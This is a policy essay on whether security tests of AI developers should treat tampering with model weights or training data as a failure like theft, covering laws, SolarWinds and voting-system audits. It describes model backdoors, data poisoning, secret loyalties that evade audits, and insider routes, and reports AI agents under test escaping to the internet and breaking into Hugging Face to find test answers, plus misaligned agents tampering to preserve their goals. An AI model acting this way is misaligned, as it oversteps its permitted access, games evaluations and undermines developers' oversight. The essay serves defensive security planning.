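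The practices deal mainly with agents that exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an incident under these practices requires a significant "uninstructed" action, one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. If somebody deliberately backdoors a model, its resulting actions count as instructed, so they aren't the primary cause of such an incident. The developer would presumably treat the tampering as an ordinary cyberattack.

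That is a reasonable way to separate a misbehaving agent from a sabotaged one, but it assumes the developer knows whether an attacker trained the agent to misbehave, and the developer may not know that when the agent first does something strange.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, treats altering model weights the same way as stealing them. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover practices to secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

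The reporting duty is much narrower. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must report when someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates weights without authorisation if this results in death or bodily injury. They have 15 days to report after discovering the incident, or less if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury.

If an intruder replaces a checkpoint with a backdoored one and the developer notices before release, this part of the law requires no report because nobody has been hurt. It would also require no report if the developer released the model and found the backdoor a year later, provided the backdoor had injured no one. A separate provision covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it also applies only after the harm has occurred. The law is no stricter about theft, so a developer could lose its weights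 to a foreign government without having to report it under this definition.

The definition mentions only weights, so it may not cover poisoned data. If an attacker adds examples to a dataset and the developer then trains on it, the developer's own authorised software changes the weights. A court might still call this unauthorised modification, but the wording doesn't make this clear. An executive with the power to approve a change could also argue that it wasn't "unauthorized". Banerjee and Aarne worry that executives might give a model a secret loyalty to themselves, and point out that senior leaders can often override security controls.

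New York's legislature originally passed a broader reporting duty in its RAISE Act. According to the National Law Review's 2025 description of the bill, developers would have had to disclose the theft of weights, or a critical failure of the controls that limit who can modify a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The duty would have applied even if no one had been injured, so a developer that discovered a swapped checkpoint before release might well have had to report it.

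The version of the act signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The amended text published by the New York State Senate covers unauthorised modification of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so developers don't have to report tampering that causes neither. The state will begin enforcing the law in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

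Pozza, Scott and White find that New York uses the same language as California on the framework that developers must publish. Yet the New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, sums up the security duty as preventing "model theft". People easily use theft as shorthand for security, even when the law they are describing covers more.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The main security commitment concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Tampering comes up in the provisions on insiders, which cover sabotage, including by AI models themselves, and call for checks of training data for signs of tampering.

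The code's reporting duty is more useful here than either American one. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was injured. The code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example, but a swapped checkpoint could reasonably count too. The code also calls for independent security reviews and red-teaming, but it doesn't specify that testers should try to change a model.

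### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly described security as protection from theft. In the versions in force during 2025, Anthropic designed the security standard for its most capable models to stop attackers from stealing weights. Google DeepMind tied its security commitments to RAND's security levels, which focus on theft, and presented those commitments as defences against exfiltration.

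Nevo's criticism of the DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks of that period was different, and concerned how strong their protection was. DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and he found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies often rewrite these documents, so neither complaint necessarily applies to their present policies. A developer could also answer this kind of criticism by moving from SL2 to SL4 without promising anything about unauthorised changes.

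### Precedents from nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long treated theft and sabotage as separate threats. Its rule 10 CFR 73.1 sets out "design basis threats", the attacks that a nuclear site's defences must be able to withstand. One is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public through radiation exposure. The other is the theft or diversion of enough weapons-usable uranium or plutonium to be of serious concern. The attackers are much the same in both cases and include armed groups, insiders and hackers. A power plant may hold little that a bomb-maker could use and still need strong defences, because an attacker can do great harm without stealing anything.

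The commission tests this at power plants at least once every three years. A mock attack force tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe and pretend to destroy it. The plant's guards do badly if the attackers "destroy" a set of components whose loss would damage the reactor core, so testers can score sabotage without damaging any equipment.

The comparison is imperfect because the effects of tampering are harder to predict for a model than for a reactor. Engineers know fairly well which pumps and power supplies a reactor needs, so a referee can predict what losing them would do. Nobody can predict as confidently how a released model would behave after an attacker added a few hundred documents to its training data.

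Security tests at European banks are a closer parallel because they involve software and data. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities select important financial firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates real attackers against the systems the firm uses every day. Under Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, which governs these tests, threat intelligence specialists first write a report proposing at least three attack scenarios. At least one must compromise the availability of a service, at least one the integrity of data and at least one the confidentiality of information.

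The firm's control team, the small group that knows about the test, then selects at least three scenarios to carry out. The requirement to include integrity applies most clearly to the proposed scenarios, so a firm offered a longer list might have some room to choose scenarios that don't cover it. But the planners still have to consider integrity, which they could overlook in a test that started from how someone might steal the weights.

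A bank can also judge the result more easily than an AI developer can. If a red team shows that it could alter a payment record, the bank can check the record against its customers' instructions and other banks' books. An AI developer has no independent record of what a newly trained model's weights should have been.

| Rule or proposal | Is integrity a goal? | Must someone report tampering? | Must someone test for it? |
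|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard | Yes, for models and training inputs | No specific duty to tell the authorities | For hardware. For weights, only exfiltration tests |
| Nevo's proposal | Yes | No specific duty | Proposes quarterly exercises, with no stated failure condition for tampering |
| Banerjee and Aarne's proposal | Yes, the main goal | Proposes voluntary sharing of information about threats | Proposes exercises that include attempts to poison models |
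| The US memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes | No specific duty | Agencies must test the integrity of systems they adopt. Joint red-team exercises are optional |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for unreleased weights | Only after death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk | No specific test |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Yes, in the same terms as California | Only after death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk | No specific test |
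| The EU code of practice | Partly, through its provisions on insiders and training data | Yes, if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | Calls for red-teaming, but not specifically for tampering |
| US nuclear rules | Yes, as protection from sabotage | Yes, for actual or attempted sabotage | Yes, through mock attacks on power plants |
| EU rules for testing banks | Yes | Yes, if it amounts to a major incident | The proposed scenarios must include one on data integrity |

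## Whether tampering should fail a test as theft does

The case for counting tampering as a failure depends on four premises: an altered model can do harm comparable to a stolen one, defences against theft don't reliably stop tampering, capable attackers would want to tamper and could, and a referee can score the result fairly. The premise about defences has the best support. The other three hold for some kinds of tampering but not yet for all, which affects how a developer should include tampering in a test.

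### How the harms compare

Tampering can affect everyone who relies on a model because the altered model stays in service, whereas a thief gets a private copy.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI coding agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of one such agent. Once released, the agent adds subtle security flaws to American software, but rarely enough that they pass as ordinary AI mistakes. The developer finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

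Banerjee himself has doubts about this story. In a separate post, he says a backdoor triggered by American code in general would activate so often that someone could quite plausibly find it before release. One triggered only by an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only software that contains the phrase. This tradeoff limits the damage from a basic backdoor, although a narrow one could still be useful against a particular target.

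The form of tampering closest to theft is a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals for anyone who knows a password. It gives the attacker much of what a thief would get, namely the use of a capable model without its restrictions. But unlike a thief, the attacker has to use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice and can shut it down.

Banerjee considers sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe threat in the long run, partly because a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models. His argument assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that it is hard to prove the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them.

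The claim that tampering and theft do comparable harm is therefore more convincing for tampering with future models that help build their successors than for the narrow backdoors researchers can build today. But tampering should count as a failure if it is serious enough that a developer should be expected to prevent it, even if it does less harm than theft. Making a model quietly weaken government software would qualify.

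### Whether restoring a checkpoint undoes the damage

One objection to treating tampering like theft is that theft is permanent. A developer can't recall a copied file but can replace an altered checkpoint with a clean one. That is a good reason to be more lenient about a change that the defenders catch within the hour.

However, the developer can only restore what it knows was damaged. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to check their records for even a crudely damaged checkpoint. Even a noisy intrusion can go unnoticed for days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. The SolarWinds intruders, who were trying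 to stay hidden, went undetected for 14 months.

Restoring the weights also doesn't fix what the altered model has already produced. In the 2028 scenario, the developer could replace the coding agent in an afternoon, but its flawed code would still be running in banks and government agencies. Banerjee warns that a poisoned agent could also generate poisoned training data for later generations, so the developer would have to check every model descended from the altered one. If the poison entered during pre-training and proved hard to remove, Banerjee and Aarne think the developer might have to restart the run, at a cost they call "financially catastrophic".

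A stolen model tends to lose value as newer models overtake it, even though the thief keeps it forever, while a hidden change can spread further the longer it goes unnoticed. Reversibility is therefore a reason to give defenders a chance to find and undo a change before they fail the test, but not a good reason to ignore changes they never find.

### Why theft defences leave gaps

Limits on outgoing data, such as RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour, help prevent theft because model weights are so large. Tampering can require far less data, and that data is incoming. Banerjee and Aarne put the 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues at about 287,000 tokens, a little over a megabyte of text. Even if the developer also applied RAND's limit to incoming data, an intruder could upload all 250 documents in about three hours.

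Nobody could apply such a tight limit to a system that has to take in trillions of words. A limit on incoming data would be more useful against a swapped checkpoint, because a substitute trained elsewhere is as large as the original. The limit wouldn't help if the intruder could train the substitute on the developer's own machines.

A theft test partly covers tampering, because an intruder has to get in before changing anything and some defences make both attacks harder. But defenders can pass a theft test just by stopping the weights from leaving. Suppose the red team takes control of the server that holds the weights but can't get the file past the limit on outgoing data. If theft is the only failure condition, the defenders pass, even though the team could have altered any of the weights. Other people can tamper without access to the weights, such as a contractor who writes examples for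 post-training.

Some thefts matter mainly because they make tampering possible. On 31 March 2026, attackers with suspected links to North Korea compromised Axios, a widely used code library. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to a certificate OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. These signatures help computers recognise the applications as genuine.

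OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it made Mac users update their applications in case someone tried to distribute a fake application. A signing key is tiny, so a limit designed to stop terabytes from leaving would hardly slow its theft. Anyone who stole the key that a developer uses to sign model checkpoints might likewise be able to make substitute weights look genuine. A referee who watched only for stolen weights would miss the theft of that key.

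### Who would tamper

Banerjee and Aarne identify four main groups of potential attackers. The table gives their reasoning about each group, including misaligned AI agents, which are AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend.

| Attacker | Reason to tamper | Likely way in | Main constraints | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Military or political advantage | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, retaliation, a limited supply of zero-days | The most likely to attack |
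| Insiders | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign state, an executive's ambition | Access they already have | Prosecution, though executives face weaker checks inside the company | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Preserving their own goals, for example in a successor model | Their work inside the developer | Limited abilities, and the risk that the developer retrains or retires them | Probably not yet capable, but may be in the near future |
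| Terrorists | Spreading their cause or damaging US military systems | Mostly public data | Little money or expertise | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed |

These ratings are judgements, without probabilities attached. They also leave out criminal gangs, which matter a great deal for theft. Gangs can sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it, but Banerjee and Aarne see little money in altering one. They consider a possible exception, in which someone biases a model that investment firms use and bets on the resulting price movements, but they think this would be too unpredictable to compete with simpler crimes. A red team that imitates a criminal gang is therefore a better stand-in for thieves than for the people most likely to tamper.

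Banerjee and Aarne doubted that states would bother to sabotage models yet, because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI and because AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. The second reason may already be getting weaker, since the US memorandum of June 2026 contains rules for AI systems that American forces depend on. Their doubt also covers only sabotage, not backdoors or secret loyalties, which would give a state something it could use.

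The risk is hard to estimate from history. Banerjee knows of only a few public cases in which a state sabotaged another's technology. He mentions Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA fed Iran flawed designs for nuclear weapons. He suggests that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. That is a fair point, but it means the true number can't be estimated from public cases.

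The evidence that outsiders want to influence models is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. Banerjee cites a preliminary study of the Pravda network in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. Almost all of the few references to Pravda sites were on subjects with little reliable coverage. The researchers thought gaps in the available sources explained this better than deliberate manipulation of training data.

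*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one released frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This doesn't establish that anyone trained the model to do so. But if an executive did order such training, a red-team exercise would be a poor way to catch it, because the staff carrying it out would have permission.

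### What happened at Hugging Face

The July breach is the most informative recent case because the attackers were AI agents and gained the ability to make changes. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

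The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so for OpenAI the attack came from inside. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

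The agents do not appear to have altered any models or datasets that Hugging Face hosts for the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no evidence of such tampering and had checked its published software and found it clean.

The agents did gain permission to change source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later technical report. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to that code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. The agents read an internal database but didn't write to it.

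These findings come from the victim's own investigation, and noze noted in its summary that no independent forensic report had yet confirmed them. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to make one. The company's statement about database writes covers only the machines it examined.

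The breach is good evidence that AI agents can gain write access at a major AI company, but it doesn't suggest that these agents wanted to change a model. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They needed to copy answers, and altering a model wouldn't have helped. They might have altered the grader or the stored results if that had been the easiest way to get a high score. This is conjecture, but a developer that gives agents hard tests on its own systems has reason to consider it.

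Banerjee and Aarne think AI systems probably can't yet carry out an attack on integrity. The breach showed that some models can now break in, at least with their safeguards reduced. But giving a successor model a hidden goal that survives the rest of its training takes a separate skill, and the agents at Hugging Face never tried to do it.

### Whether the result can be fair

Hugging Face could check its packages because it had a record of what they should contain. A referee can check a finished checkpoint the same way, so a red team that swaps one leaves evidence both sides can accept. A model in training is harder to check, because its changing weights have no stable hash. Banerjee and Aarne think training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly may help, but they consider developing them an area for research.

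A realistic test could also damage the model. Attackers in nuclear exercises only pretend to destroy equipment, but a red team that actually poisoned a training run might ruin it and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want teams to attack an isolated copy of the pipeline, though they say they aren't confident this is realistic enough. Staff might watch a copy more closely than the real pipeline, or less closely, and an intruder who succeeded against the copy might have failed against the real one.

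It is least clear how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, since its effect may not be known until the model is finished. The referee therefore has to choose between a long, expensive experiment and a narrower finding, such as that the developer accepted an altered file. The narrower finding can still be fair as long as nobody presents it as proof that the released model would have misbehaved.

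Poisoned public data also raises a question of responsibility. Someone who puts text on a website hasn't broken into anything, and the developer's security staff can't control what people post online. Banerjee describes a case that may not have involved an attack. He believes that xAI's model Grok 4 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny because xAI had trained it on posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and he knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. If he is right, xAI had a problem with its data filters, but it would be odd to say that its defenders had lost to an intruder.

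A test of weight protection should therefore exclude text that the red team publishes openly and the developer collects in the normal way. It should include any change the team makes after the data has arrived, and any change to the filters. The 2028 scenario includes a case between these two. The intruders break in and study the filters, then plant text on public sites, knowing it will get through. They alter nothing inside the company and take no weights. The referee could treat the theft of the filters' code as a failure of secrecy, whatever happens outside the company.

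The remaining objection is cost. A test for tampering needs people who understand machine learning and people who can break into networks, and it may need a replica of the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting with one or two volunteer companies and adding two or three more in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

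Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools, has been cited as a precedent. The defences proved so weak that the exercise led to the creation of what eventually became Cyber Command. This supports realistic exercises in general, but it doesn't help a developer decide how much to spend on testing for tampering when the same money could pay for a harder test of theft.

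### One verdict, two verdicts or an audit

Suppose a red team reaches the weights and fails to copy them out, but swaps a checkpoint unnoticed. Three reasonable ways of reporting this would give the public quite different impressions of the developer's security.

Under a single verdict, the developer fails if testers can either steal the weights or tamper with the weights or training pipeline. This rule is simple and prevents the developer from trading one protection for the other. It also fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that the government should cover confidentiality and integrity in one standard, so companies don't have to follow several competing ones.

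But a single verdict would not show which defence had failed, and any dispute over the evidence of tampering would cast doubt on a clear result about theft. Present screening for poisoned data is weak, so the strongest red teams might always get some through. If so, every developer would fail, and the verdict would no longer show which companies could protect their weights from theft.

If the test gives two verdicts, a developer that stops theft but not tampering passes on the first and fails on the second. The result about theft stays as clear as it is now, and the developer learns what to fix. The parties can also set a different difficulty for each verdict, for example by testing theft against a top intelligence service and tampering against a well-placed employee. The main drawback is that a developer may advertise the pass and say little about the failure. Banerjee and Aarne want the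 results of government exercises to be classified, which would prevent this, but the public wouldn't see either verdict.

One exercise could produce separate verdicts on theft and tampering. Banerjee and Aarne do want separate exercises, but they would divide them by skill, to get around the shortage of teams that can both break into systems and corrupt a model. Intelligence agencies would attempt the break-in, and specialist firms would start with access and attempt the tampering. The drawback is that neither team has to show that it could carry out a whole attack. A real intruder might get in but have too little time or access to do what the specialists did.

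If theft is the only failure condition, the developer in the example passes, and auditors examine integrity separately. This is the cheapest option and puts no training run at risk. Auditors can spend months on records that a red team would never see. They are also better placed to ask why an executive approved an unusual change, or how public data got through the filters.

This approach has the weakness that Nevo saw in security checklists. An audit might confirm that two people must approve each new checkpoint but miss a way for an intruder to get around the rule. Examining the model afterwards may not reveal the tampering either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports low detection rates for auditors who could study only a model's behaviour, even when they knew whom it was loyal to.

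Publishing separate verdicts on theft and tampering from the same exercise looks like the best of these options for now. A developer could then fail for an undetected change to a checkpoint, where the evidence can be clear, and the referee wouldn't have to guess how a few poisoned documents would have affected a model months later. Audits would still have to cover public data and changes that executives have approved, because a red team can't assess either by breaking in.

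## Where to draw the line for a successful tampering attack

If an undetected change means the developer fails the test, the parties have to agree how far the change must get and what counts as detecting it. A red team might show that it could overwrite a checkpoint, actually overwrite it, or wait until the developer releases the altered model. In the first two cases, the developer could argue that its remaining defences would have stopped the attack.

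### Five possible failure events

Suppose the red team wants to replace a checkpoint with a backdoored one. The table lists five points at which the referee could declare success, each harder to reach than the one before.

| Failure event | Whom it would fail unfairly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write access: the team could alter the checkpoint | A developer whose next check would have caught any alteration | Tampering without direct access, such as talking an employee into making the change |
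| Persistence: the team altered it, and the alteration lasted for an agreed time | A developer that had already abandoned this checkpoint | A change that the team reversed once it had taken effect |
| Promotion: the developer accepted the altered checkpoint into the next stage or into release | A developer that accepted it but caught the mistake an hour later | A change to the served copy after release |
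| Behaviour: the resulting model did what the team intended | A developer that caught the change before the model did any harm | An attack that got past every defence but didn't work because the team trained its backdoor badly |
| Concealment: all of the above happened, and the defenders had not detected it by the deadline | Hardly anyone | The same badly trained backdoor, and an attack that the defenders detected but didn't stop |

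Write access is easy and safe to test, because the team can prove it by leaving a harmless marker file. But some people and programs need write access for training to continue, so an intruder who gains it has defeated only one layer of protection.

If the parties require a change to persist for an agreed time, that time should include at least one of the developer's routine checks. Otherwise the team would get credit for a change that nobody had a chance to see.

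Promotion is the first event in which the developer itself makes a mistake, because a person or an automatic check accepts something it should have rejected. Promotion usually leaves a record, and the referee can confirm it without knowing how the model would have behaved. For the served copy, the parties can count the moment it starts answering requests as a promotion.

A change in the model's behaviour is the most convincing evidence of harm, but whether the testing team can produce one depends partly on luck and on its skill in machine learning. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of poison worked far better with one trigger than with another. If the test requires such a change, a developer that let a poisoned file through could pass because the team chose an ineffective poisoning method, and a real attacker might choose a better one.

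The best failure condition is probably that the developer promotes an unauthorised change and does not detect it by the deadline, whether or not the change has the intended effect. If the team also succeeds in changing the model's behaviour, the referee can report that separately.

### The five events at SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack is a useful check on this choice because the company and its investigators have published dates for most of the steps.

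| Event | When the attackers reached it |
|---|---|
| Write access | Inside the development systems by January 2019, and certainly able to alter the product by October 2019 |
| Persistence | October 2019, in the finished product but not in the stored source code |
| Promotion | October 2019 for a trial insertion, March 2020 for the backdoor |
| Behaviour | Some time after the March 2020 release, on customers' machines |
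| Concealment | Until 12 December 2020, when SolarWinds learned of the attack |

SolarWinds revised the date of first access as the investigation went on. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the company at first dated the compromise of its development environment to 4 September 2019. In May 2021, SolarWinds said the intruders had been in that environment and other internal systems for at least nine months before October 2019. Tucker (2021) reported in *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* that the company's chief executive gave January 2019 as the date and described the early activity as reconnaissance. So it isn't clear that the intruders could alter the product that early.

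The SolarWinds attackers could insert code into Orion, the company's network-management software, by October 2019. That month's version appears to have contained changes meant only to test whether they could do so, according to the SolarWinds update of January 2021. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the program that inserted the backdoor was probably ready on 20 February 2020, the date investigators found in the file. SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June. The attackers removed their code in June, six months before anyone told the company about it.

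A referee who checked only the stored source code could easily have concluded that the SolarWinds tampering did not persist. The attackers' program restored the original source file after each build, and SolarWinds found that nobody had modified its source code repository. But the change lasted in every copy that customers installed. An intruder could likewise alter a grader during reinforcement learning and restore it when the run ended, and the effect would remain in the weights.

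The tampered updates also carried SolarWinds's digital signature. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, the company signed several of them between March and May 2020 and posted them on its update site. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) also describes the backdoored component as a version of a signed one. A company can approve and sign a file that has already been tampered with, so its signature doesn't prove that the file is sound.

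Some widely repeated figures also need correcting. Nevo mentioned 14 months of access, which fits the time from the October trial to the discovery, but the published dates show that the intruders were inside for almost two years. The figure of 18,000 organisations is SolarWinds's upper limit for customers who downloaded an affected version, and some of them never installed it. The company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, well below the 200 or more in Nevo's account.

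If the line were drawn at promotion, SolarWinds would have failed in October 2019, five months before any customer received the backdoor. By then the attackers had shown that they could get their own code into the product, and they only had to change what that code did. A referee who waited for malicious behaviour would have let the October trial pass as harmless.

### Software independence

SolarWinds failed to detect the attack for more than a year, but we can't tell from this whether it could have detected it sooner. Voting machine researchers have worked on the difference between undetected and undetectable changes for two decades.

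In the early 2000s, many American counties bought touch-screen voting machines that kept no paper record. If someone questioned the result, officials could only trust the software. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed avoiding such machines. They call a voting system software-independent if no undetected fault or alteration in its software can cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still contain errors that nobody has found, but if one of them changes the winner, there must be evidence that would reveal it.

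Paper ballots counted by a scanner meet this requirement. A corrupted scanner may report the wrong winner, but officials can count the ballots by hand. Rivest (2008) stated the principle in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*: "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The US guidelines for voting systems adopted it in 2021.

Several checks don't meet the requirement. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software isn't enough, because certified software may contain errors. Running a mock election on some of the machines isn't enough either, because malicious code might detect the mock election and work correctly until it ends. Rivest and Wack also reject a second electronic record from another company's machine, because both records depend on software that nobody can fully verify.

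Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, turned the definition into mathematics and found gaps in it. Let S be the correct software, S′ any altered version, and E′ an election run with S′. An audit examines the evidence from E′ and returns "true" if it finds nothing wrong and "false" if it does. In one of their stronger versions, the system is software-independent if, for every S′ and every E′, at least one of these holds:

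- the result of E′ is one that S could also have produced from the same votes
- Pr(audit of E′ returns "false") > p₀

Here p₀ is the lowest acceptable chance of detection. Without it, a nearly useless audit would satisfy the definition. Jamroga and colleagues imagine auditors who pick one paper ballot at random and compare it with its scan. If the software has altered 2% of the scans, the auditors have a 2% chance of finding an altered one. The system meets the original definition because the alteration is detectable in principle, but nobody would want to rely on such a system.

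The revised wording also requires the audit to return "true" for every correct election. The original wording did not penalize false alarms, so an audit that rejected every result would have satisfied it.

### How far this carries over to training

Rivest and Wack were writing about elections, so their idea applies to AI only by analogy. The equivalent requirement would be that an undetected change in the training pipeline can't cause an undetectable change in the released model.

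The analogy works fairly well for finished files. If a developer records a checkpoint's hash when it approves the checkpoint, that hash can serve as the paper ballot. But the hash must be kept somewhere that an intruder who controls the storage can't reach. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) similarly points out that, in elections, the definition doesn't determine which evidence to trust, and that a paper trail is useful only if it is complete and intact.

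It works much less well for training itself. In an election, the ballots determine the right answer before the software starts counting, whereas nobody knows in advance what a model's weights should be. Poisoned training data is more like a problem Rivest left out of his definition than like a miscount. A voting machine might display one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others and so influence how people vote. There is no correct result to compare with at that stage, because the voters haven't chosen yet.

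Randomness makes the comparison even harder. Rivest allows software to break ties at random, as long as every outcome is legal. Two training runs can also produce different weights without any tampering, but nobody can list every acceptable set of weights.

Therefore, probably no developer could show this property for its whole pipeline today. The idea is still useful after defenders fail a test. The referee can ask whether any of the developer's records would have exposed the change if someone had looked. If so, the developer needs to run its checks more often or more carefully. If not, it needs to keep a new kind of record.

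### What counts as undetected

In a test of weight protection, a change is undetected unless, by the detection deadline, the defenders have identified the altered item through the developer's normal checks and stopped using it.

Rivest counts detection by anyone except the adversary, which makes sense for an election because the public has to be able to trust the result. A security test measures one developer's protection, so only detection by that developer's defenders should count. Detection by the few employees who know about the exercise doesn't count. A warning from outside, such as the one SolarWinds received after FireEye found the attack, doesn't count either, although a developer should welcome one in a real attack.

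The parties should list the developer's normal checks before the exercise begins. Jamroga and colleagues point out that whether a change is detectable depends on the set of audits considered, which must be legal and practical. If a developer could find a backdoor only by examining one checkpoint for a year, it has no practical protection against that backdoor. The defenders may investigate an alert as thoroughly as they normally would, but they shouldn't hire extra investigators because they have heard that a test is under way. Jamroga and colleagues let the attacker know the audit strategy but not its random choices. The same rule would suit a red team, which could know that staff inspect a sample of the data but not which part.

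The deadline should depend on what the developer can still undo. For a late change, the obvious deadline is the model's release, since customers rely on the model from then on. But if the change is made early in pre-training, release may be months away, and the developer could lose most of a training run by then. In that case, a deadline some days after promotion would be fairer to the red team and more useful to the developer.

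An alert that nobody reads does not count as detection. Jamroga and colleagues warn that the ability to detect a fault doesn't mean anyone will run the check or act on what it finds. An unread alert may help an investigator later, but in the meantime the developer keeps using the altered model. An alert that somebody reads and dismisses doesn't count either. If an automatic check blocks the file, nobody needs to read an alert, because the developer never promotes the change.

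Defenders could also cheat by reporting every checkpoint as suspicious. A report should therefore name the altered item and give a reason that the referee can compare with the red team's records. The referee should also count how often the defenders flag unaltered items.

### Noticing, identifying and restoring

This definition requires defenders to identify the altered item because people often notice that something is wrong without finding out what. In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system but didn't grasp the significance, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). SolarWinds later found two customer support cases that it believes may have been related to the attack. It had investigated the first with the customer and two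 outside security companies, and none of them had found the cause.

If noticing something wrong counted as detection, a referee might have credited the defenders with detecting the attack while SolarWinds was still distributing the backdoor. Defenders did not identify the attack until December, when FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) traced the malware to tampered Orion updates.

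Restoring a trusted state took longer. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, expected removing the attackers from compromised networks to be "highly complex and challenging". Five months after the discovery, SolarWinds said it had substantially completed its investigation and believed the attackers were no longer active in its systems. It had also begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to compromise all three in the same way.

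Rivest and Wack treat recovery as a separate, stronger requirement. A voting system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without rerunning the election, for instance by counting the paper ballots. The AI equivalent would be to recover a sound model from a clean backup without repeating the training run.

The referee should record when the defenders notice a change, when they identify it and when they restore a trusted state, but of these three times, only the time of identification should affect whether they pass. A developer that finds poisoned data within two days and immediately halts the run has defended itself well, even if it then needs six weeks to repeat the lost training. To pass, a developer should also have to stop using the altered item, so one that identifies a backdoored checkpoint and releases it anyway should fail.

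### Who can authorise a change

The failure condition applies only to unauthorised changes, but authorisation is hard to judge when the person making the change has legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Including "secret" helps because an executive may have the power to approve a change while hiding what it does.

A security test needs its own definition of a successful tampering attack because criminal law doesn't settle where to draw the line. Banerjee and Aarne say that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the act covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

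A sensible one is that a change is authorised only if the people named in the developer's written rules approved that particular change, knew its purpose and recorded their approval where others can examine it. Permission to use a system is therefore not permission for everything that someone might do with it. An engineer whose job is to edit a post-training dataset may correct bad examples, but planting a backdoor in the same file is unauthorised. (In an exercise, the developer has of course agreed to let the red team make changes. The referee has to judge them as if it hadn't.)

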